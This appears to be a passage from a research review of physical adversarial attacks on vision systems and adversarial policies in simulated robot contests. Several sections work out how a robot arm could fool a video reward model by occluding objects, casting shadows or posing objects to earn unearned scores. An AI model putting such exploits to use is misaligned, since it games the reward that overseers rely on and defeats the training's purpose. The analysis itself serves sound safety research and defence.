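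These numbers look very different from those of Lu and colleagues, whose altered signs had little effect on a detector in a moving car. Part of the difference is that Eykholt and colleagues optimised over many views and Lu and colleagues over one. Eykholt and colleagues also attacked classifiers, which received images already cropped to the sign and resized. Lu and colleagues had named this as a possible reason for such successes. Eykholt and colleagues had also built the two classifiers themselves and knew every parameter. The 84.8% figure also doesn't show where along the road the other 15.2% of frames occurred, which matters a good deal for a real car.

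### Signs in front of production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* describes the first drive-by tests against a car's own recognition system, run by engineers at Harman, a supplier of car electronics. The engineers could see only the car's final reading of each sign, so they designed patterns for speed-limit signs to fool their own classifiers and hoped that some would also fool the car. They expected fewer than 5% to do so. Printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been slow and expensive, so they first showed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away and from up to 45 degrees to either side, and ran the photographs through a classifier they had not used to make the patterns. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it read the clean sign correctly. The engineers chose by hand which of these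 to print.

They then drove the car round a test track at 30 to 70 km/h, over several hours and in changing light. About 40% of the printed signs fooled it, and those signs did so on almost every lap. All the signs had already passed a demanding test, so the 40% is not an estimate for adversarial signs in general. Some signs unexpectedly froze the car's recognition system for about a minute. The engineers counted this as a success, but counted it as a failure if the car ignored a sign. The consistency from lap to lap is more telling than the 40%, because whether the attack worked depended mostly on the sign, even though speed, lane position and light all varied. The earlier test may have contributed to this, since it kept only patterns that worked from many positions.

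One car from one maker can't show how common such weaknesses are. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars of model years 2023 and 2024. All four came from a group of five brands that, by their estimate, made up at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, with one doing both, so there were five functions to attack. Wang and colleagues chose the three published hiding attacks that had carried over between models in physical tests. Hiding attacks aim to make a detector miss a sign, and one of the three was a version of Eykholt and colleagues' attack adapted to detectors. None of the original code was public, so they rebuilt all three. They computed a pattern for each attack against each of two stand-in models,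 which gave six patterns. Testing each pattern on each function made 30 combinations, and they drove past the sign three times for each.

The car read the sign correctly in every run for 28 of the 30 combinations and missed it in every run for the other two. Both failures involved stop signs and the same car, which still read every altered speed-limit sign. The patterns' average success rate across all combinations was 6.67%, compared with the 51.6% average that the original papers reported from tests on other academic models.

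The two successes were hard to predict from those earlier figures. Eykholt and colleagues' attack had carried over to other academic models only 18.9% of the time, yet it worked on this car in all three runs. The attack with the best record, 89.8%, never worked on any of the four. Success also depended on which stand-in model Wang and colleagues used to compute the pattern. Eykholt and colleagues' attack worked on the car when computed against the detector Faster R-CNN and failed when computed against YOLOv5, while the other successful attack worked with YOLOv5 and failed with Faster R-CNN. So the commercial system was more vulnerable than academic models to a few particular patterns and more resistant to the rest. Wang and colleagues could not inspect the system to find out why.

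They tested only on sunny afternoons, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park and starting about 50 metres from the sign. Three identical outcomes show that the result repeats under those conditions, but not whether it holds in others. The two successful patterns might do worse at road speed or at dusk.

### Memory across frames

Wang and colleagues suspected that the patterns were failing partly because of something in the cars, and not only because an unknown model is hard to attack. They parked each car, showed it a sign for 1 or 3 seconds, hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved in every trial as if the sign were still there. These cars evidently store a sign's type and position once they have read it, and delete this record only after passing the spot. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for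 less than 3 seconds.

For such a car, the share of frames in which an attack succeeds is a poor guide to whether the car ends up with the wrong information. A hiding attack has to succeed at every moment of the approach, because one clear reading is enough for the car to remember the sign. An appearing attack, which makes a car see a sign that isn't there, has to succeed only once. Suppose an approach consists of *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and an attack succeeds in each stretch with probability *x*. Then

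chance of hiding a sign = *x*^*m*, and chance of planting one = 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*.

With *x* = 0.5 and five stretches, both attacks succeed in 50% of frames, but the hiding attack works 3% of the time and the appearing attack 97%.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to the three hiding attacks. They printed the patterns, photographed them outdoors and tested them against the models they were made for. The table gives the share of frames in which each attack hid a stop sign. The first column shows Eykholt and colleagues' attack, and the other two use Wang and colleagues' labels.

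| Distance to the sign | Eykholt and colleagues | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average over distances | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Estimated chance that a car with memory misses the sign | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

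Both attacks have gaps in the distances at which they work. Eykholt and colleagues' pattern hides the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but between 5 and 10 metres, which every approaching car has to cross, the detector finds the sign in nine frames out of ten. FTE's gap is between 15 and 20 metres. An average success rate of about 50% doesn't show these gaps, but they determine whether an attack works against a car that remembers earlier detections.

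The last row is an estimate averaged over three driving speeds and a range of assumptions about how long the car must see a sign before storing it. The estimate also treats the stretches of road as independent. If a condition such as glare lasted for the whole approach, successes and failures would cluster, and the true chance of hiding a sign would be higher than the formula gives.

Memory has the opposite effect on attacks that plant a sign. When the attackers knew the model, the SIB work's appearing attack succeeded in only about a third as many frames as its hiding attack. After allowing for memory, however, Wang and colleagues estimated the appearing attack's chance of success at 87.6%, nearly twice the hiding attack's 45.1%. Against models the attackers did not know, the estimates were 64.2% and 12.4%. Making an appearing attack work over a wider range of distances may therefore add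 little. One published refinement nests a small pattern for short distances inside a larger one for long distances. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it raised an appearing attack's frame-by-frame success by about 22 points, but the estimated chance of planting a sign rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

Memory only partly explains the failed attacks on the four commercial cars. The car without memory also read the sign correctly in all six of its combinations. The car that missed its stop signs had memory, so the two successful patterns must have kept the sign hidden over the whole distance from which the car would normally have read it.

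The same arithmetic applies to a robot whose reward model scores video, but the outcome depends on how engineers combine the scores. If one high-scoring frame is enough for an attempt to count as a success, an exploit only has to mislead the model once, like an appearing attack. If every frame or every camera view has to score highly, the exploit has to work throughout the attempt, like a hiding attack. The people who set up the training therefore partly determine the range of conditions in which an exploit has to work.

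### Seven objects, mapped by distance and angle

Wang and colleagues varied only the distance, along a straight road, while Yuan and Zhang also varied the angle. Yuan and Zhang used seven objects, each in its own scene: three road signs (stop, slow and speed limit), a binder, an envelope, a book and a laptop. Starting from one photograph of each object, they computed a patch meant to make an image classifier give the object a particular wrong label. They printed the patch, attached it to the object and photographed the object from many positions. They tested the patches on the same classifier they had used to compute them, so this was a white-box attack, the easiest kind. Over all positions, the classifier gave the intended label to 45.26% of the photographs.

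They wanted to replace most of this photography with simulation, so they built a digital copy of each scene by 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs and can draw it from any viewpoint. They embedded the patch in the copy and rendered it from the same camera positions as the real photographs. For comparison, they also used a simpler method, warping a flat image of the patch to match the viewpoint and pasting it onto a picture of the scene. EOT usually simulates new views in much the same way.

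| Distance | Angle from head-on | Real photographs | Digital copy of the scene | Pasted-on patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| under 1 m | over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
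| over 3 m | under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| all | all | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

Within a metre of the object, the real patch's success rate falls from 62.57% head-on to 0.19% beyond 45 degrees. The second figure implies a sample of at least about 525 photographs. Pasting the patch into pictures taken from the same positions gave a rate of 59.85%. Yuan and Zhang explain that a pasted patch looks much as it does from the front, whereas a real patch on a real surface looks like a thin sliver from the side. An attacker who tested a patch only by pasting it into pictures would have badly misjudged where it works.

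The results between 1 and 3 metres don't fit this account. At that distance, the attack succeeded most often in the steepest group, at 66.89%, the highest rate in the table. Yuan and Zhang don't explain this. Chance variation in the photography is an unlikely reason, because the digital copy gave a similar 61.63% from the same positions. However, the groups pool seven objects, and some may contain mostly photographs of one or two objects whose patches happened to work well from the side. We can't tell without a breakdown by object, and the table has no figures for steep angles beyond 3 metres. It supports the claim that success varies greatly with position, but not a general rule that patches stop working at 45 degrees.

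Yuan and Zhang report 99.30% agreement between their digital copies and reality. They calculate this as 1 minus the gap between the two overall success rates, so errors in different groups can cancel out. The pasted-on patch scores 93.54% by the same measure, even though it is wrong by 60 points in one group. Comparing the results group by group is more useful. The digital copies are within about 5 points of the photographs in every group up to 3 metres, but they overstate success by 15 to 17 points beyond that. Yuan and Zhang therefore limit their main conclusions to short and medium distances.

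### What widened the range

The digital copies let them test design choices on a scale that would have been impractical with printed patches. They used 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of objects photographed from all sides, and rendered 2,457 views of each. Every patch again started from a single photograph of its scene.

The strength of EOT made the largest difference. Patches that Yuan and Zhang optimised without it had almost no success once the camera left its original position. Small simulated changes, such as rotations of up to 5 degrees, helped a little. A stronger setting, with rotations of up to 20 degrees and sizes from 0.7 to 1.25 times the original, made the patches work over a considerably wider range of distances and angles. An even stronger setting, with rotations of up to 30 degrees, gave no consistent further gain. Yuan and Zhang take this to mean that the simulated changes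 have to be about as large as the real ones, and that larger ones add little.

They also tested the kinds of simulated change separately. Rotation, perspective, shifting and scaling accounted for nearly all of the benefit when the camera moved to the side. Blur, noise, image compression and lower camera resolution had almost no effect on their own, although adding them to the geometric changes helped across distances. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, by contrast, blur and noise destroyed most of the fine patterns. A patch is large and boldly coloured, so it survives a poor image much more easily. The main difficulty with a patch is that its shape and size in the image change as the camera moves.

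Larger patches succeeded more often, but they failed at the same distances and angles as small ones, and it hardly mattered whether a patch was round or square. Penalising the size of the colour changes left the range nearly the same, which suggests that a somewhat less garish patch need not be weaker. A term that favours smooth patterns helped slightly near the best distance. Yuan and Zhang found no clear difference between setting the printability penalty to zero and setting it to five times its usual weight. They made this comparison on rendered scenes, where no printer had distorted the colours. It shows that the penalty does little to weaken the attack, but testing whether it helps a printed patch would require photographs of printed patches.

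Yuan and Zhang then tested patches meant to make a detector miss a traffic sign, using 28 driving scenes recorded by Waymo, a company that develops self-driving cars. Detectors sometimes miss small or slanted signs that have no patch, so Yuan and Zhang subtracted the misses on clean scenes. As the view changed, the remaining misses fell faster than they had for the CO3D objects. The fall also depended on which way the camera moved. A roadside sign is to one side of the car, so it looks more slanted when the camera moves one way and less slanted when it moves the other. The detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR were vulnerable from different views, even on the same scenes. The range of views where a patch works therefore depends on the patch, the place and the model, and measuring it for one detector gives limited information about another.

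Yuan and Zhang took patches that worked on an object, such as a book, in one scene and put them on the same kind of object in other scenes. Success dropped almost to the rate for objects with no patch. This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' claim that their patch could attack any scene, because they averaged over many pictures, while Yuan and Zhang made each patch using only one. Most published attacks need to work in many scenes, but a robot that trains and collects its reward at a single workbench would earn just as much there from an exploit that failed at every other bench.

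## Attacks that only move objects, place stickers or cast light

The attackers who made the patches described so far could choose the colour of every point on them. A robot arm at a workbench has to work with the objects in front of it, its own body and whatever light falls on the table. Several research groups have attacked vision models under roughly these limits, changing only an object's position, its orientation or the light on it, and most of them counted how many tries the search took. They published between 2018 and 2023 and attacked networks from before 2021, so their success rates are poor estimates for today's models. Their findings about how an attacker's freedom relates to the errors it can cause are more likely to still apply.

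### Feasible changes and their side effects

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes attacks in which the attacker cannot set a model's input directly. Its main case is malicious Android apps. A detector converts each app into a list of numbers, such as whether the app asks for a certain permission, and classifies the list. An attacker can compute which numbers to change but has to deliver a working app, and there may be no working app with exactly those numbers.

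Let *z* be the real object, φ(*z*) the list of numbers that the model receives, and **T** a sequence of changes to the object. The attacker looks for the **T** that minimises

*f*(φ(**T**(*z*))), where φ(**T**(*z*)) = *x* + δ* + η.

Here *x* = φ(*z*) is the original list, and *f* is the highest score of any other label minus the score of the label the attacker wants, so the attack succeeds when *f* falls below zero. δ* is the change the attacker would make if free to edit the numbers. The last term, η, contains what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features, which change only because the result has to be a possible object. For example, an attacker may try to make an app look harmless by adding a function call that harmless apps contain, but the call needs parameters and imported code, which change other numbers in the list.

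For a robot, *z* is the scene at the start of an attempt, **T** is the arm's movements and φ is the camera, so φ(**T**(*z*)) is the image written above as *t*(*s*(*a*)). If a reward model would give a higher score when one corner of the picture is dark, the gripper can darken that corner by hovering over it, but then the forearm crosses the picture and casts a shadow on the table. These extra changes, η, follow no particular direction, so they may raise or lower the score. But if δ* is already the strongest change the rules allow, they can only weaken the attack or leave its strength unchanged.

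Pierazzi and colleagues put four kinds of limit on **T**. A malware author may be able to add code but not remove it, the app must still do its harm, a human analyst should find nothing odd, and the disguise has to survive routine clean-up such as the removal of unused code. All four have counterparts for a robot. The arm can push, lift, turn or shade things. The task must still fail, because a high score is not an error if the drawer really does open. The scene has to look plausible only if a person reviews the videos. The scores have to survive resizing, compression and changes in viewing conditions.

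They also proved that an attack through the real object is possible only if an attack on the numbers is possible, and that it is certain to be possible if the attacker can also produce every permitted change of the numbers exactly. People who edit image files can do this, but a robot arm cannot, which makes it more like the malware author. The theorems therefore do not settle whether the arm can produce a reward model's adversarial inputs.

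Pierazzi and colleagues explain that an attacker without gradients can start with random changes to the object and learn from experience which ones to pursue. Reinforcement learning on a robot searches in the same way, so the number of tries matters as well as the final success rate.

### Ready-made textures and plain rectangles

Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, used reinforcement learning to place patches on ImageNet pictures. The agents could only use textures from a ready-made stock. Yang and colleagues had generated 30 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, imitating the typical surface of, say, a lionfish. For each patch, an agent chose a position in the picture (two numbers), a texture (one) and which piece of the texture to cut out (two). The classifier returned its probabilities after each try, and the agent's reward rose with the probability of the target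 label or, when any wrong label would do, as the probability of the true label fell. Yang and colleagues trained new agents for every picture, using the training itself to search for an attack.

When any wrong label counted as success, the agents needed about 1,000 queries per picture and covered 3% to 5% of it. These attacks reduced the accuracy of four classifiers from around 70% to below 1%. When the agents had to produce a specific wrong label that Yang and colleagues had chosen in advance, they needed several thousand queries and covered more of the picture, but they succeeded at least 97% of the time.

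They repeated the tests with plain coloured rectangles. The agent now chose 21 numbers, which set the corners and colours of three rectangles. It could still reduce accuracy to zero, but used nearly all of its 10,000 allowed queries. It got the classifier to give a label chosen in advance only 25% to 28% of the time, even after covering 14% to 19% of the picture. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because a plain patch can remove information from a picture but cannot add any.

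This applies directly to robots, because a forearm in front of a camera is close to a plain patch. An exploit is also more like an attack aimed at a chosen label than one that accepts any error, since it has to raise the score. The comparison isn't exact, because an attack on a reward model with five possible scores has far fewer outputs to avoid than one on a classifier with 1,000 labels. For some tasks, hiding things may be enough. If an arm is told to clear a table and the reward model sees the table from one camera, the arm may earn a high score by holding its forearm in front of the last cup, much as the office robot of Amodei and colleagues closes its eyes. Hiding things wouldn't work for an arm told to open a drawer, because the picture has to contain something like an open drawer.

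Yang and colleagues also attacked a network trained to resist small pixel changes. A fine-grained, 100-step white-box attack lowered its accuracy only from 61.6% to 45.5%. The plain rectangles lowered it to zero while covering 0.48% of the picture, about a tenth of the area they had needed against ordinary networks. This was one network, but the result suggests that hardening a reward model against fine patterns may not protect it from coarse ones.

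All of these figures come from image files. A program pasted the patches in, so they never had to pass through a camera.

### One sticker in the right place

Wei, Guo and Yu (2021), in *Adversarial Sticker*, also gave up the choice of texture and used ordinary cartoon-like stickers. They searched for the position and angle at which one sticker on a person's face would make a face-recognition network identify the person as somebody else. The sticker couldn't cover the eyes or mouth. They counted position and angle as two parameters, because each permitted position had a single index number. Their evolutionary search kept a group of 120 candidate placements, combined and shifted them, and retained the better ones.

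In two collections of faces, 96.5% and 97.8% of the faces that a sticker could disguise had their successful placements clustered in one or more areas. The search therefore tries spots around the best placements it has found so far. On one network, FaceNet, combining this with a scoring rule that adapts during the search raised success from 29% to 76% and cut the queries from 1,107 to 478.

Because there were so few parameters, Wei, Guo and Yu could also try every permitted position at 30 angles, stopping at the first success.

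| Network | Every placement: faces fooled | Queries | Evolutionary search: faces fooled | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 79.52% | 11,640 | 76.26% | 478 |
| SphereFace | 67.31% | 13,128 | 64.08% | 629 |
| CosFace | 73.89% | 12,804 | 69.82% | 484 |

The search found nearly all the successful attacks with about a twentieth of the queries. But for between a fifth and a third of the faces, depending on the network, no tested placement of that sticker worked. An attacker would need more freedom with those faces, such as a different sticker or a second one, because a better search would not help.

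Impersonating a chosen person was harder. Wei, Guo and Yu chose the easiest target, the person the network already ranked second, and the search still succeeded for only 30% to 51% of faces.

The placements also worked on real faces. Nine people wore a sticker in the computed position and turned their heads in front of a camera, and the networks misidentified them in 82% to 98% of the video frames. Wei, Guo and Yu describe these as results for some of their subjects, so the range may overstate the attack's success. They didn't use EOT. They credit the result partly to using a sticker, which avoids the errors of printing a computed pattern, and partly to the bunching of effective positions, which makes a slightly misplaced sticker likely to work. The calculation had to account for how a flat sticker bends over a cheek. Without that step, the networks misidentified people in only 33% to 60%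 of frames.

The same method fooled a road-sign detector on 83.5% of test images, with 435 queries on average. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes black or white stickers that go in the same place on every street sign, so an attacker has to find the position only once.

### Shadows, coloured film and a steered laser

In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) cast triangular shadows on traffic signs, which adds no material to the scene. They estimated from photographs of real shadows that a shadow multiplies an area's lightness by 0.43 on average and hardly alters its colour, so they fixed the triangle's darkness at that factor and searched for the six coordinates of its corners. They used particle swarm optimisation, in which each of a group of candidate triangles moves towards both the best triangle it has found and the best found by the whole group.

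On image files, the shadows changed the classifier's label for 98.23% of American signs after an average of 91 queries, and for 90.47% of German signs after an average of 127. Zhong and colleagues had first removed pictures of signs that were already dark. With a weaker shadow that left the shaded area 70% of its lightness, success fell to 73% on American signs and 67% on German signs, and the average search took about 300 queries. Using a shadow with nine corners instead of three raised success on the German signs from 90.8% to 97.6%.

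In an outdoor test, a piece of cardboard held up in sunlight cast a shadow on a speed-limit sign while a camera filmed the sign, moving towards it. The classifier got all 220 frames wrong and labelled 96% of them "speed limit 35" instead of 25. In a dark stairwell, with a flashlight in place of the sun, it got 95% to 100% of the frames wrong for four signs. The search for these shadows used EOT, averaging over the original picture and ten random variations, so it needed eleven evaluations of the classifier for each candidate triangle, compared with one in the search on image files.

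Zhong and colleagues could not make the classifier output a label of their choice, and they suspect this is because shadows can change an image in too few ways. They accepted the first wrong label they found and ran a second search to make it stable. This method is less useful to a robot exploiting a learned reward, because the robot needs a high score and the first wrong score it finds may well be low.

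They also tried a simple defence, adding random shadows to the training pictures. The share of American signs that withstood the attack rose from 1.7% to 40.9%, and successful attacks needed about nine times as many queries. Accuracy on clean signs fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. The attack still succeeded on most signs, but engineers could use a similar method to make a reward model less sensitive to the shadow of a robot's arm.

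An attacker can also change the light between the object and the lens. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, a 2023 survey, describes an attack that places a coloured film between the two and reports success rates of 80.8% indoors and 86.7% outdoors.

*Embodied Adversarial Attack* (Sun, Huang and Wei, 2023) studied a situation closer to that of a trained robot. In a driving simulator, an agent shone a laser at a traffic sign as a car approached. The beam always passed through the centre of the sign, and the agent chose its slope, width and wavelength (and therefore its colour). The agent learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, from rewards that depended on how three image classifiers read the sign. It was then tested against three other classifiers on drives it had not trained on, without any feedback about their answers. It fooled them in 16%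 to 73% of frames, depending on the sign and the classifier. On one of these classifiers, the trained agent succeeded in 39% to 65% of frames, compared with 0% to 13% for random beams.

The agent outperformed a single fixed beam per sign, optimised with EOT, in all twelve combinations of sign and classifier, though Sun and colleagues gave EOT only a tenth of the training data. The agent's advantage is that it can change the beam during the approach to suit where the sign appears in the car's view. A robot policy that watches its own scene could adjust in the same way, so an exploit that works only under narrow conditions at any one moment might still last a whole attempt. But Sun and colleagues did not test a real laser, and they estimated the sign's position with a network they had trained in the same simulator.

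### Turning the object

The last group of attackers only moved or rotated objects. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 detailed 3D models of vehicles and street objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, on a plain background. They changed only six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. Inception v3 labelled ordinary side and front views correctly 83% of the time. When they drew all six numbers at random, its accuracy on the median object was 3.09%.

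This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the random poses included buses that were upside down, far from the camera or so close that a door filled the frame, and a person might struggle with some of them too. The size of the change needed to turn a correct answer into a wrong one is more informative. Starting from poses that the network got right, a rotation of about 8 to 10 degrees or a sideways shift of two pixels was typically enough.

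The poses also produced a wide variety of errors, even though each object's shape and colours stayed fixed. Counting only the network's answers with more than 70% confidence, the median object received 240 different wrong labels, and the 30 objects together received 797 of the 1,000 available labels.

Alcorn and colleagues then tried to reach particular wrong labels. For each object, they took the 50 wrong labels that had come up most often and searched for a pose that would produce each one. Random search succeeded in 78% of trials. A second method, which estimated gradients by slightly changing one pose parameter at a time and comparing the classifier's outputs, succeeded in 92%. It needed up to about 2,100 queries per trial, counting 300 to find a starting pose and 18 for each of 100 steps. Both success rates would probably be lower for labels picked at random, because each object was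 already known to produce all of its target labels.

Most of these poses also fooled other networks. On a sample of them, AlexNet and ResNet-50, two classifiers trained on the same pictures, were wrong more than 99% of the time, and the detector YOLOv3 was wrong 75.5% of the time. But only 10.1% of AlexNet's errors and 27.7% of ResNet-50's had the same wrong label that Inception v3 gave. If reward models also differ in how they err, averaging several of them could protect against odd poses better than the high error rates suggest, because a robot would need all of them to err in the same direction.

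There is less evidence from real cameras for attacks that only move objects than for attacks that use stickers or shadows. Alcorn and colleagues found photographs on the internet that the classifier got wrong, showing real vehicles in unusual positions, and matched those positions with their 3D models.

### Easier to search, with fewer errors to find

An attacker who has only a few numbers to choose can search their possible values thoroughly. If each number has ten settings, two numbers allow 100 combinations and six allow a million, while the roughly 420 joint values of the drawer experiment allow about 10^420. Neighbouring settings also give similar pictures, so the attacker can look for better settings near good ones, as Wei, Guo and Yu's search does.

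Moving a sticker by one pixel barely changes the picture, so thousands of placements give the network far fewer separate chances to make a mistake. Every picture shows the same face with the same small sticker. If the network handles that kind of picture well, no placement works, which is probably what happened with the faces for which every placement failed.

| What the attacker chooses | Free numbers | Average queries (any wrong label) | Success, any wrong label | Success, a chosen label |
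|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of ready-made texture (Yang and colleagues) | 5 per patch | 756–1,280 | over 99% | 97–100% |
| Plain coloured rectangles (Yang and colleagues) | 7 per rectangle | about 9,700 | 100% | 25–28% |
| Place and angle of a sticker (Wei, Guo and Yu) | 2 | 442–691 | 43–82% | 30–51% |
| Corners of a shadow (Zhong and colleagues) | 6 | 91–127 | 90–98% | not achieved |
| Laser beam, simulated (Sun and colleagues) | 3 | none after training | 16–73% | not tried |
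| Pose of an object, simulated (Alcorn and colleagues) | 6 | 1 or 2 | 97% of random poses | 92% of trials, for labels already found |

The rows come from different tasks and networks, so small differences between them mean little, but the number of free parameters is clearly a poor predictor of success. A shadow and a pose each take six numbers, yet shadows never produced a label the attacker had chosen, while poses produced hundreds of labels. This is probably because poses give more varied images. A shadow can only darken part of a sign, while a change of pose can make an object fill the frame, shrink to a dot or show its underside. The number of parameters is still a fair guide to how hard the search will be, but the number of errors it could find depends more on the variety of images those parameters can produce.

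The share of successful settings also matters when a robot has a limited number of attempts. Suppose an arm picks its actions at random, and 1% of the possible choices would earn an undeserved high score. Over 86 attempts, about as many as in the drawer experiment, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^86, or 58%. If the share is 0.01%, the chance is 0.9%, and even the 5,040 attempts of a *CriticHack* training run give only 40%. Real training isn't random, since it usually begins with a policy that can already do part of the task. Exploits that resemble ordinary attempts should therefore turn up sooner than these figures suggest, and unusual ones later or never.

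The attackers' query counts are not directly comparable to 5,040 robot attempts, even though they seem small enough to fit within that number. Each query changed one picture by a known amount and returned precise probabilities. A robot gets a coarser signal, such as a score from 1 to 5, from scenes that differ a little each time. It also has to find both a placement and the joint movements that achieve it.

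### What an arm could do itself

Changing an object's pose is the easiest of these attacks for a robot arm. A gripper holding a mug can vary all six of Alcorn and colleagues' pose parameters, within its reach. The gripper also appears in the image and covers part of the mug, which is a side effect in Pierazzi and colleagues' sense. Once the arm lets go, gravity leaves only the mug's position on the table (two numbers), its rotation (one number) and a choice of a few sides to rest on. Many of the strangest poses in the simulated tests had buses hanging in mid-air at odd angles, which no object can hold without support.

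To a single camera, a coloured block that a robot arm holds in front of a drawer handle looks much like a sticker on the handle. The arm can only use the colours and patterns on the table, though. Yang and colleagues' agents could choose from 30,000 textures, while a workbench might have a few boxes, a towel and a printed packet. With plain objects, the arm can only hide things from the camera.

Any robot arm casts shadows, but Zhong and colleagues needed one strong light for their shadow attack and say that it works poorly under several. In a laboratory or kitchen with ceiling lights on all sides, the arm's shadow would be faint. A single bright lamp beside the robot would make the shadow a larger part of the reward model's input image. A robot with an ordinary gripper has no laser to shine and no coloured film to put in front of the lens, but it could use a torch or a sheet of tinted plastic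 left on the table if the camera is within reach.

None of these experiments tested a model that takes an instruction and scores a video, as current reward models for robots do. Such a model has usually been trained on many more images than Inception v3, and those images may have included more objects at odd angles, but varied training data can help only narrowly. When Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on random poses of their 30 objects, its error rate on those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but it was still 89.2% on other objects from the same classes. The more recent *Tex3D* attacks on OpenVLA, a robot policy rather than a reward model, suggest that newer models can still fail badly, though those attackers could choose the texture.

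Unlike these attackers, the arm can also use its own body, which is in nearly every picture the reward model scores and whose posture it can change at every step.

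## Agents that fool another agent by how they move

An adversarial policy learns to make another agent fail through what it does in an environment they share. It can only move its body, and cannot place stickers, steer a laser or edit the other agent's input, so it is the attacker that most closely resembles a robot arm in reward training. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) showed that ordinary reinforcement learning finds such policies in simulated contests between two robots.

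### A frozen opponent

The contests come from earlier research at OpenAI and run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. Sumo Humans has human-shaped wrestlers and Sumo Ants has four-legged ones, and in both games a wrestler wins by staying up after its opponent has fallen. Instead of camera images, each robot receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

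The OpenAI researchers had trained the robots for 680 to 1,360 million time steps by self-play, in which each robot practises against old versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze the policy of one robot, the victim, and trained an attacker against it for 20 million steps, between 1.5% and 2.9% of the victim's training.

Freezing the victim turns a contest into an ordinary learning problem. In a game between an attacker α and a victim ν, the next state depends on the current state *s* and both actions, which we can write as *T*(*s*, *a*_α, *a*_ν). A frozen victim draws its action from a fixed rule π_ν, so the attacker in effect faces an environment with only one player:

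*T*_α(*s*, *a*_α) = *T*(*s*, *a*_α, *a*_ν), with *a*_ν drawn from π_ν(· | *s*).

The attacker had black-box access, so it could observe the victim's actions but not its parameters. It learned with PPO from a single reward at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave told the podcast AXRP (2020) that a desktop PC could run these experiments in under 24 hours.

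The attackers did not learn to play well. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* (2020) describes a goalkeeper that drops to the ground and wiggles its legs while the striker dances sideways and falls over. In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker never stands up, and the runner falls without any contact between them. In Sumo Humans, lying down would lose the bout at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over while trying to tackle the attacker in 88% of their bouts.

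Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, repeated the attack in the same games. They also tested their own version, in which a second network learns to imitate the victim and passes the attacker a prediction of the victim's next action. The table shows how often the victim's opponent won. The first two columns of figures come from slides by Gleave and colleagues, and the rest from Bui and colleagues.

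| Game | Normal opponent | Attacker | Normal opponent, retest | Attacker, retest | Attacker with imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% | 38% | 56% | 67% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% | 28% | 48% | 89% |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% | 7% | 22% | 72% |
| Sumo Ants | – | – | 39% | 10% | 3% |

Normal opponents have very different win rates in the two studies, perhaps because the researchers picked different victims from the several that OpenAI had released. It is safer to compare attackers with normal opponents within each study, and in both studies the attack helped in You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend. Different scoring may explain part of the disagreement in Sumo Humans. Gleave and colleagues gave the attacker a win when the victim fell untouched, which the original rules count as a draw. In the retest, the same attack won 22% of bouts but won or drew 61%.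 The attack did badly in Sumo Ants in both studies. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a separate reproduction, reports a 71% win rate in You Shall Not Pass, again by an attacker that falls down and moves seemingly at random.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any sufficiently strange opponent would confuse these victims, using one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo contests, so strangeness alone was not enough there. In Kick and Defend they won 30% to 50%, which makes the attacker's 93% in that game less impressive.

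### Blinding the victim

An opponent lying on the ground might still win by being in the way. To test this, Gleave and colleagues built a "masked" victim, which used the same frozen policy but received fixed values typical of an opponent's starting position instead of the opponent's actual joint positions. They then ran the same attacker against it, without training the attacker further. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker won the following share of games.

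| Blocker | Runner receives the blocker's real position | Runner receives a fixed position |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

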